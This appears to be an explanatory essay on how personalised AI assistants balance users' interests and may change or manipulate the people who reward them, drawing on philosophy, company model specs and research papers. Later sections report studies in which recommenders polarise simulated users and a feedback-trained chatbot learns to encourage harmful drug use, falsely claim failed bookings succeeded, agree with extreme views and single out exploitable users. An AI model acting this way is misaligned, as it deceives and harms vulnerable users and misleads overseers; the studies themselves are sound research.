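Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on a set of personalised writing and classification tasks. She also answers the objection that a separate model for every user would cost too much. Developers can leave the main model unchanged and train a small add-on for each person, and one graphics processor can serve thousands of these add-ons at once.

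Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. That is plausible for the length of an answer that only one person reads, but less so for answers about politics, because a chatbot that always confirms its user's beliefs may also affect that person's neighbours and fellow voters. She accepts this danger but points out that aggregation can narrow debate too, citing research in which heavy chatbot use led to almost 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

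Personalisation also makes a system harder to hold to account. If a chatbot behaves differently for each user, a regulator who tests it may never see what it tells anyone else. Gârbacea replies that developers can set a common standard of accuracy and safety and let other behaviour vary. This seems right in principle, but an auditor would still have to check that the system meets that standard for many different user profiles.

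Gârbacea's answer to the worry about manipulation is less convincing. A system with a detailed profile of someone can pick the arguments and emotional appeals that will work on that person, and it could exploit vulnerable people. She replies that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation. But a chatbot with one style for everybody doesn't exploit any particular person's weaknesses, even if it suits many people badly.

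### Where personalisation should stop

Gârbacea would let developers personalise style, tone, length and technical level freely, because these mainly affect the user. She would require safeguards for sensitive topics and for questions that depend on people's values. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from content that harms others the same for everyone.

Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits, in which a lower layer can never override a higher one. The top layer is the law, which rules out content such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company sets its own rules, so one may allow a chatbot with far-left or far-right views and another may not. Users can then personalise anything that the law and the company allow.

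Kirk and colleagues draw on political philosophy to justify such limits. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, people may personalise as they like provided they don't harm others. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might set a stricter test by requiring personal choices to strengthen the common good. A chatbot that always agrees with its user might pass Mill's test if the harm to others is too indirect to count, but it would probably fail the stricter one.

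People whose needs differ most from a system's default have to do the most work to correct it, and implicit feedback saves them some of that work. But Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and invasion of privacy when a system infers people's traits from such feedback. They also don't claim that the user would endorse the result on reflection.

### Serving everyone, or finding rules that everyone can accept

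Even with limits on personalisation, a system still has to decide what to do when the people it affects want incompatible things. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy the preferences of all people, not just their owners, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. He imagines Harriet, who has arranged to meet a senior official on the evening of her anniversary dinner. Her loyal robot resolves the conflict by delaying the official's plane, which helps Harriet but harms the other passengers.

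A robot that weighs everyone's preferences equally can neglect its owner. In Russell's example, the robot leaves Harriet to cook her own dinner because people in a distant country need its help more. He doubts that anyone would buy such a robot.

Weighing everyone's preferences also requires comparing how strong they are. The size of a pulse or brain response is an imperfect measure of this, because it partly depends on how easy a person is to read. Suppose the car from Shih and colleagues' experiment carried both subject 1, who likes pianos, and subject 8, who likes chairs, and added up their rewards. Using the expected rewards worked out earlier, the car would receive 2.34 + 2.96 = 5.30 near a piano and −0.95 + 3.00 = 2.05 near a chair, so it would learn to slow down for the pianos. Subject 8 would lose out because the classifier responds to almost everything subject 8 sees, not because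 subject 8 cares less.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel looked for a different solution in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He expects people to keep disagreeing about morality, so he thinks developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can accept, without first deciding which beliefs are true. He considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for values that many traditions already share, such as human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and the third is to let people vote.

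Passengers who didn't know whose brain the car would read better probably wouldn't agree to let it add up their signals. They might agree to take turns, or to give priority to whoever has a train to catch. Gabriel's approach doesn't clearly favour either rule, but it excludes the worst ones and gives the losing passenger a reason to accept the result.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a single AI system to reflect many views. The system can present the range of reasonable answers, adopt whichever perspective a user asks for, or give different answers in proportion to how common they are in a population. Under the first approach, the car would offer both options and let the passengers talk it over. The second fails because the passengers ask for opposite things. Under the third, the car would slow down for pianos half the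 time and for chairs the other half.

Proportional answers make sense when people share one car, but they are wasteful when each person can have their own. In the earlier example, a chatbot that gave A to a random 51% of people and B to the rest would give only about half of them their first choice. Personalisation would give everyone their first choice.

### A taste that harms someone else

Suppose a manager uses an assistant to draft messages to a junior colleague, and edits each draft to make it crueller. The assistant learns from the edits, much as CIPHER does, and soon produces drafts so humiliating that he sends them unchanged. This is a perfect result by the measure that Gao and colleagues used, which tracks how much the user edits but not how the messages affect the colleague.

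Gârbacea would let developers personalise tone freely, but not in ways that harm other people. A cruel message involves both tone and harm, so it is better to apply her underlying principle, that effects on others set the limit. Kirk and colleagues would first ask whether the messages were illegal. Many cruel messages aren't, so the decision would often fall to the company that provides the assistant.

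Russell's machine would count the colleague's distress, but if it simply added up preferences, a manager's enjoyment of cruelty could be strong enough to outweigh that distress. Harsanyi otherwise wanted to respect people's own wants, but he excluded malice, envy and sadism from the sum for this reason, and Russell is sympathetic to this. Under Gabriel's approach, the colleague could reasonably reject any principle that allowed the messages. Sorensen and colleagues' second method, in which the AI adopts whatever perspective the user asks for, would need an outside limit to prevent the messages.

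So there is little disagreement about what the assistant should do in such a case, but recognising one is harder. Another manager may delete every pleasantry because his team prefers short, blunt messages. The two managers' edits could look alike at first, and the assistant doesn't observe how the recipients feel, which is where the cases differ. Combining feedback from many managers wouldn't help, since none of it comes from the people who receive the messages.

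### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the people involved

Companies that sell AI assistants have had to settle some of these questions in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers (the businesses and programmers who build on its models) direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

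The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), spelled out this order in detail, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its adjustable rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and finally guidelines, which cover matters such as style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar in both philosophy and practice. In 2025, OpenAI gave developers broad latitude because it trusted that those who restricted users too much would lose out to competitors. Competition is a weak protection when users can't tell what the developer has told the model, and OpenAI acknowledged that they may not know.

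Inferred preferences ranked low in this order. Context and a user's history could override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction could override the defaults, which ranked above guidelines. Tool output had no authority of its own. If the gambler's watch sent his pulse to the assistant through a tool, the assistant would presumably treat the reading as information and his request for help with quitting as an instruction. The 2026 version adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

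OpenAI also doesn't want its models to pursue the goal of benefiting humanity autonomously, and describes that goal as its own. A model that followed this approach wouldn't abandon Harriet to help strangers. It would take other people's interests into account mainly through the limits on harm and the value of care, which includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar order: Anthropic, then operators (the businesses that deploy the model), then users. The order isn't strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also be honest and considerate towards people it doesn't represent, such as the other side in a negotiation.

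OpenAI and Anthropic approach users' long-term interests differently. In its 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI emphasises agency, which it describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Anthropic more directly asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. But if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account, even if they would be more pleased in the moment to get the finished code.

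## How rewarding reactions can reward changing the person

Someone who talks to an assistant every day will probably change a little as a result, whatever the developer intended. If the person's reactions also serve as the assistant's reward, some of these changes lead to more reward than others, because the changed person supplies the next reward. For example, a reader who comes to feel uneasy without alarming news will reward her assistant for offering more of it.

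This loop doesn't always escalate. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), people choose content that fits their interests and views, the content may change those interests and views, and other experiences can strengthen or weaken the process. A chatbot user's next request may likewise depend partly on the chatbot's earlier replies, so repeated choices are poor evidence of a fixed preference. A system trained to maximize reward may misread changes in the user's preferences, and it may also learn to cause them.

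### A reward that depends on who is judging

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward function stays the same. A thermostat's target doesn't move because the heater is on. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- s is the state of the outside world.
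- θ (theta) is the person's cognitive state, which covers everything about them that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- a is the system's action.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the action leads to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ would give this step.

A single step can therefore have several rewards, one for each version of the person. One version can also judge steps that happen while the person is a different version. For example, someone who is sober now can object to a drink a barman might serve them later, when they are drunk and happy to have it.

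In the main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy video or do nothing. The video turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his current outlook. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| Who is judging | System does nothing | System shows a conspiracy video |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

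Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob gives at each moment. The first video scores −100, because Bob still has his present outlook when he sees it, and every later one scores +100. Over H steps, the videos earn −100 + 100(H − 1) and doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but the videos earn more over three (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob and keep showing him videos.

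The two Bobs disagree about the best policy, so the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do. The converted Bob gains far more points than the present Bob loses, but Carroll and colleagues argue that comparing these totals treats a point from one Bob as worth the same as a point from the other, and nobody knows whether it is. If the present Bob learned how the system adds up points, he could protect himself by scoring the first video at −10,000. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

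To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how they would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare the sequence of cognitive states under the system's policy π with the sequence when the system does nothing. The policy influences the person if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | doing nothing).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it influences the person. The influence counts even if it is only a side effect of pursuing something else. The definition depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a news feed. Researchers have compared feeds against chronological posts, random posts and no platform at all.

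### Long and short horizons

Converting Bob yields more total reward only if the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up rewards, is long enough. Suppose a person has two possible cognitive states, a particular action reliably moves them from the first to the second, and they can't go back. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then a system that adds up moment-by-moment rewards has an influence incentive once its horizon is long enough.

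The size of the gain affects only how long the horizon must be. Compared with doing nothing, converting Bob loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each later one, so two more steps more than make up for that loss. If the gain were only 1 point a step, the system would need 111 more steps to come out ahead. That is a lot for a single conversation but not for an app that someone opens several times a day. The theorem doesn't show that a real system would find such a strategy, because that also depends on its data and training. Researchers have since trained systems that do find such strategies with simulated users.

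Training a system to consider only the next reaction has risks too, because a misleading headline can earn a click at once and disappoint the reader only afterwards. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a user who falls for such headlines loses trust in the recommendations and gives lower rewards from then on. A system with a horizon of one step picks the clickbait because it doesn't count the later loss, while a system with a longer horizon picks ordinary news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

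A longer horizon may fix the clickbait problem but cause a worse one. Nobody becomes addicted to an app in one step, so a system that looks one step ahead can't learn a strategy that depends on addiction, while one that looks a hundred steps ahead might. There may also be no single cutoff between horizons that reward influence and horizons that don't. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, one point less each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested only horizons of 5 and 20 would wrongly conclude that all the horizons in between were safe.

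### Eight choices of judge

Changing the horizon can't remove every incentive to influence the person, so a developer also has to decide which version of the person should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One of them, ParetoUD, requires every version of the person to find the system's policy at least as good as doing nothing. It also rules out a policy if another that passes this test would be better for one version of the person and worse for none.

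| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it gets right | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards turning people into someone who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores earlier objections if the final self approves |
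| Initial reward | The person at the start | Gives no credit for winning over later selves | Can hold people to old wishes or make their later selves miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Allows for growth that the system didn't cause | Can't aim for better growth, and can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Rules out influence | Rules out helpful influence too, and may leave little except doing nothing |
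| Myopic reward | The present person, for the next step only | Prevents planned campaigns of influence | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version, such as a well-informed self | Can follow a well-founded ideal | Somebody has to choose the version, and serving it may turn the person into another |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves no version worse off by its own standards | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

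Developers already use several of these without saying so. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a whole session come close to real-time reward, and so does the taxi that learned from viewers' faces. Contractors who compare finished chatbot answers give something like a final reward, since they judge after the answer has affected them. A chatbot can get a better judgment from them by flattering them or hiding information, which is one explanation of sycophancy. These matches are approximate and depend on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can tell from the record which cognitive state a person was in.

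Carroll and colleagues give a strong reason to think that no objective can get every case right using only the numbers in the model. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores them at 100 and −100. Bob's case has the same numbers. Optimizing real-time or final reward gets Diana to exercise, but it also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The objectives that protect Bob, such as initial reward and ParetoUD, leave Diana on the couch. A developer could favour the present Bob and the energetic Diana, but only by relying on a judgement about conspiracy videos and exercise that isn't in the numbers.

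### Holding people to their earlier wishes

Under initial reward, the system can't increase its reward by changing the judge, but it can do so by preventing the person from changing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him the videos. If he later happens to doubt them, the system will use more videos to bring him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new feedback every month may not help, because a person who is locked in will keep asking for the same thing.

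Another example is a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot helps a human player. The player starts out enjoying only the delivery of finished soups, but comes to like whatever task they do. A robot that maximises initial reward would block the player from putting an onion in a pot, even when this would improve their score, because they might come to enjoy adding onions and deliver fewer soups. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block the plates until the player started adding onions, because each soup takes three onions and someone who enjoys adding them has more to enjoy.

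People sometimes ask to be held to an earlier wish. In another example, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction has more authority than a preference a developer happened to record on a particular day, because she meant it for exactly this situation. The gambler who asked for help quitting is in a similar position. But an assistant that could never accept a change of mind would be as bad for Alice as one that gave in at once, since she may have recovered or learned that her doctor was wrong.

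In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered someone who longed to be a poet when young and no longer cares about it. Most people would say the old desire gives him no reason to write poems now, although they would also say that a young worker has a reason to save for a pension she doesn't yet care about. We seem to give future desires more weight than past ones. A system that maximises initial reward does the opposite, and the desires it serves become more out of date over time.

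Carroll and colleagues turn Parfit's case into an example. Derek dreams of being a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that maximizes initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every step at −10. An assistant that maximizes final reward also pushes him into poetry, but stops just before the end so that he is dreaming of being a poet again when he gives the final verdict.

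Parfit doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, since every judgement comes from a particular moment. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes, as a compromise, that people choose by a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. In a simple version for Bob, the present Bob and the converted Bob both score every step, with weights w and 1 − w. Doing nothing is then worth 10w − 100(1 − w) a step, and the videos are worth −100w + 100(1 − w). With equal weights, the videos score 0 and doing nothing scores −45. The present Bob needs a weight of about 65% to prevent his conversion.

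Averaging is better than letting one self decide everything, but the result depends on the weights. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant step forward, but warn that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. A further danger with an assistant is that the converted Bob, if allowed to reset the weights, will give himself more weight, which creates a new incentive for the system to convert him.

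### Teaching, therapy and manipulation

Many people would thank a trainer who got Diana off the couch but object to a system that converted Bob. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in something else, such as how the system influences the person or whether the change is good for them.

One approach is to ask the people concerned. In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Bob's conversion passes this test because the videos also change his later judgement. Pettigrew therefore suggested in 2022 that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it. Bob's conversion rightly fails this stricter test. Diana's nudge may still pass, because Pettigrew asks for a person's view all things considered, and she may resent the nudge while accepting that she will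 be glad of it in an hour.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, look at the influence itself and identify four marks that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- Incentive: changing the person increases the system's reward during training.
- Intent: the system behaves as if it were planning how its influence will serve its objective.
- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
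- Harm: the person ends up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

Incentive and intent can help predict which systems will keep influencing people, but they don't distinguish a manipulator from a teacher, who also means to change her pupils and may earn more if she succeeds. One possible test of intent is to alter how the influence works and see whether the system adapts. If videos stopped working on Bob and the system switched to podcasts, his conversion would look less accidental. Carroll, Chan and colleagues stress that intent in this sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers.

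Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Being hidden distinguishes it from persuasion, which offers reasons people can assess, and from coercion, which removes their acceptable options. Deception is one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely announcing a visit from their mother. On this account, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is visible and helps people think. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, because it works without people noticing and relies on a bias. Susser and colleagues add that such manipulation may still be justified if it does enough good.

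This explains much of the difference between a good therapist and the system that converts Bob. Suppose a chatbot tells a man which of his habits of thought it is questioning and why, and he can disagree. It may change him deeply, but he can follow what is happening. The system that picks Bob's videos doesn't tell him that it benefits from converting him, and he couldn't easily find out.

But openness isn't enough to make influence legitimate. A betting app could announce that it times its offers to the gambler's pulse, and he might still be unable to resist them. Susser and colleagues suspect that in most cases of open temptation or guilt, someone has tried to hide their strategy and failed. That explanation doesn't fit the app, which openly exploits his weakness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good indicator of manipulation but warns against tying the two too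 closely. Covertness is also hard to measure. People may agree that a system changed them simply because a researcher asked, and even its designers may not know how it works.

Harm is no easier to measure, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If we compared people with how they were at the start, we would count anything they learned from the news as a suspicious change. Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm of manipulation is to autonomy, the ability to decide for oneself. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence.

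*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which an AI system manipulates users if it covertly steers them towards an objective hidden from them. It uses shifts in belief as a measurable sign of manipulation, but such shifts aren't enough to identify it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. If the AI did this by giving people reasons they could check, it persuaded them rather than manipulated them. In another experiment they cite, writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Suggestions that appear as someone types are harder to recognise as an attempt to change their mind.

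### Making the course of change the target

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, so developers should govern how preferences change. Their system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only in ways that meet five conditions:

- It keeps conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values within a limit.
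- At the end of the period, the person doesn't seriously regret how things went.
- The system changes the person's preferences only so far and so fast.
- It doesn't add factual errors to the beliefs on which those preferences rest.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

For the third condition, Kanwal and Tran compare the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the system's influence at time t is

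Δ_t = d(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀).

No single Δ_t may exceed one limit, and their sum may not exceed another.

These conditions are less restrictive than ParetoUD, which Kanwal and Tran criticise because doing nothing always passes and would often be the recommendation. A trainer could nudge Diana within the limits even though her tired self objects. The conditions also offer Bob several protections, though some of them fail. The converted Bob has no regrets, so the second condition wouldn't protect him, but the fourth would if the videos made false claims. The reader of alarming news has less protection. If every flood story is accurate and she comes to want more of them, little except the limit on influence protects her.

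As written, that limit compares only averages, so it could register zero influence from a policy that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would correct this. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a teaching system with a human tutor, which would leave room for ordinary education. They acknowledge that doing nothing is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They leave open how to measure preferences and where to set the limits, and they haven't tested the proposal on people. The proposal is a useful list of the decisions a developer has to make, but it doesn't yet include a method for making them.

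### Assistants that slow the change of social norms

If lock-in affected most people at once, it could slow down a whole society. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, study this with a mathematical model in which everyone has a personal assistant. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's picture of those values, and E for the values that would suit current conditions. For a single user, leaving out friends and random variation, the model is

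rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V),

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

The user learns from the world at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture of the user at rate λ. The number α, called alignment strength, measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards that picture. Because the picture is based on the user's past behaviour, the assistant always pulls the user towards how they behaved before.

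When conditions change at a steady speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind. With the simulations' default settings of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whose assistant exerts no pull (α = 0) is 20 steps behind. The delay doubles to 40 steps at the default α of 0.1 and reaches 100 at 0.4. Faster updating shortens the delay, to 25 steps when α is 0.1 and λ is raised to 0.4.

In the simulations, which by default include 1,000 users who also influence one another, a stronger pull slows recovery after a sudden change in conditions. Users also keep using an assistant that holds them back. They decide how much to rely on it by how well it matches their own values, so if both are out of date in the same way, nothing seems wrong to them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding any mismatch.

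The delay can also spread to institutions that follow public opinion. If they adjust to people's values as fast as people learn from the world, the formula gives half the outside speed of change without any pull from assistants, and a third at the default settings.

The model usefully shows which quantities matter, but its main conclusion is close to an assumption. Tomašev and colleagues prove that a stronger pull always makes users and their assistants fit a steadily changing world less well. This is unsurprising because the pull in the model is towards the past and the world is moving away from it. They used no data on how strongly real assistants pull people, or on whether that pull is towards the past. An assistant that introduced its user to new arguments would have the opposite effect. "Lock-in" is also a strong word for what happens in the single-user equations, because the user always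 catches up eventually if conditions stop changing. However, at the default values of w and λ, the slow part of the recovery takes about six times as long with an α of 0.5 as with no pull.

The model also assumes that the best values are those that suit current conditions. Someone who resists a cruel new norm counts as badly adapted, and an assistant that helps them keep their old values counts as hindering their adaptation. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that resistance can be a moral duty and say they aren't making ethical claims, but their suggested remedy depends on the same assumption. The assistant would influence the user less, and update its picture of them faster, whenever their values were far from E, so it would have to know which values people ought to be moving towards.

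## Experiments with simulated users

Theory can show that a system would earn more reward by changing or exploiting people, but not that training would lead it to do so. To test this on real people, researchers would have to release a possibly manipulative system, collect reactions, retrain it and release it again, many times. That would be expensive, and hard to justify to anyone who received harmful advice. Most researchers therefore use simulated users, programs that react to a system's output. Simulation also lets them decide who can be influenced, and change one trait of a user while keeping the rest the same. But the designer, or the language model playing the user, determines how a simulated user reacts.

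### Recommenders that change their audience

A news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks accurately can score better by making its audience more predictable, either by changing what people like or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to guess. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulated such a recommender. Whenever it put an article at the top of the page, the type of user who saw it became more interested in similar articles. Users also came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't.

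The recommender was therefore bound to change its audience, and the researchers tested whether the training method affected how much. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, in which 20 recommenders learn side by side and the worst fifth are regularly replaced by copies of the best fifth. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, it caused more change only when accuracy was above 60%.

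A simpler test shows why making a system short-sighted may not prevent manipulation. In each round, a learner could cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in that round and raised it by a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and under ordinary training the learners almost always did. When the researchers added population-based training with a large population, many learners cooperated. No learner was looking ahead, but population-based training favoured those whose earlier cooperation was now raising their scores. A company that tries out several recommenders and keeps the one with the best monthly figures may be selecting for long-term influence in the same way.

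Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier choices. This largely solved the problem in the simple test but didn't work well for the news recommender.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that looks ahead. It offered each simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers assumed that each article from the opposing side would make users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised.

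The recommender used Q-learning, like the simulated car that slowed down for pianos. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their views. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it mostly offered centrist articles.

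A rough calculation shows why including right-wing articles can increase total clicks from the strong left user. Thirty left-wing articles would earn an average of 12 clicks from this user. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%. Those eight would earn about one click, but the remaining 22 left-wing articles would earn 16 or 17.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation and chose a learning method that is guaranteed to approach the highest-reward policy with enough training. The experiment therefore shows that polarising users earned the most reward in this small world, not that a commercial system would discover that policy. A crude policy that recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to the most-clicked source earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans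 find this worrying, because training kept leading to the polarising policy even though a less harmful one did almost as well. It also suggests that a developer could have avoided the manipulation here with little loss of reward.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups

These recommenders could only choose between a few kinds of article. A chatbot can write anything, so it has many more ways to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Meta had already given it safety training.

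A language model wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. In each round of training, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its answers from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these marks and started the next round with the updated version. They used this procedure in four settings.

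| Setting | Situation | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, gambling or theft | Approval of the user's wishes | Encourage the user |
| Bookings | The user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always fails, and the user can't see this | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
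| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the simulated user then has a good experience | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | The user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Before training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, except in some of its answers in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling medicines from the pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her on how to avoid being noticed. Some of the behaviour also spread to other tasks. A chatbot trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about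 bookings.

When the researchers then asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An online post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, describes a prompt in which thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully after taking methamphetamine. The chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Written reasoning doesn't always show how a model reaches its answer, so this isn't proof that the chatbot deceived itself. But its caring tone could easily mislead a developer who relied on such reasoning to find manipulation.

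This experiment differs from the case of Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist because the converted Bob gave higher rewards. The conversations with the chatbot had only one or two rounds. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot mostly learned what users already rewarded and gave them more of it. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" better describes deeper and more lasting changes to a person. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. Their results therefore don't confirm the theory that longer horizons make manipulation more rewarding.

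### Targeting 2% of users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people who are struggling would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their harmful plans, and the rest did so when it gave sound advice. The chatbot also had notes about each user, which might describe an exploitable user as easily convinced by the chatbot and another user as someone who made their own decisions.

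Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It treated the exploitable users almost as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share. In one comparison, a simulated restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days told a chatbot trained with 10% exploitable users that he could barely stay awake at work. The chatbot told him to take a small dose when notes about him said he was overly dependent on its guidance, but warned him against a relapse when they said he was open to other ways of managing stress.

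The chatbot learned to target exploitable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one version of the experiment, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned whom to target even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages and notes, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

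This strategy earns high ratings because the chatbot can tell users apart and encourage drug use only among those who respond well to it. If it had to treat everyone the same, encouraging drug use would please 2% of users and put off the other 98%, so the ratings would discourage it.

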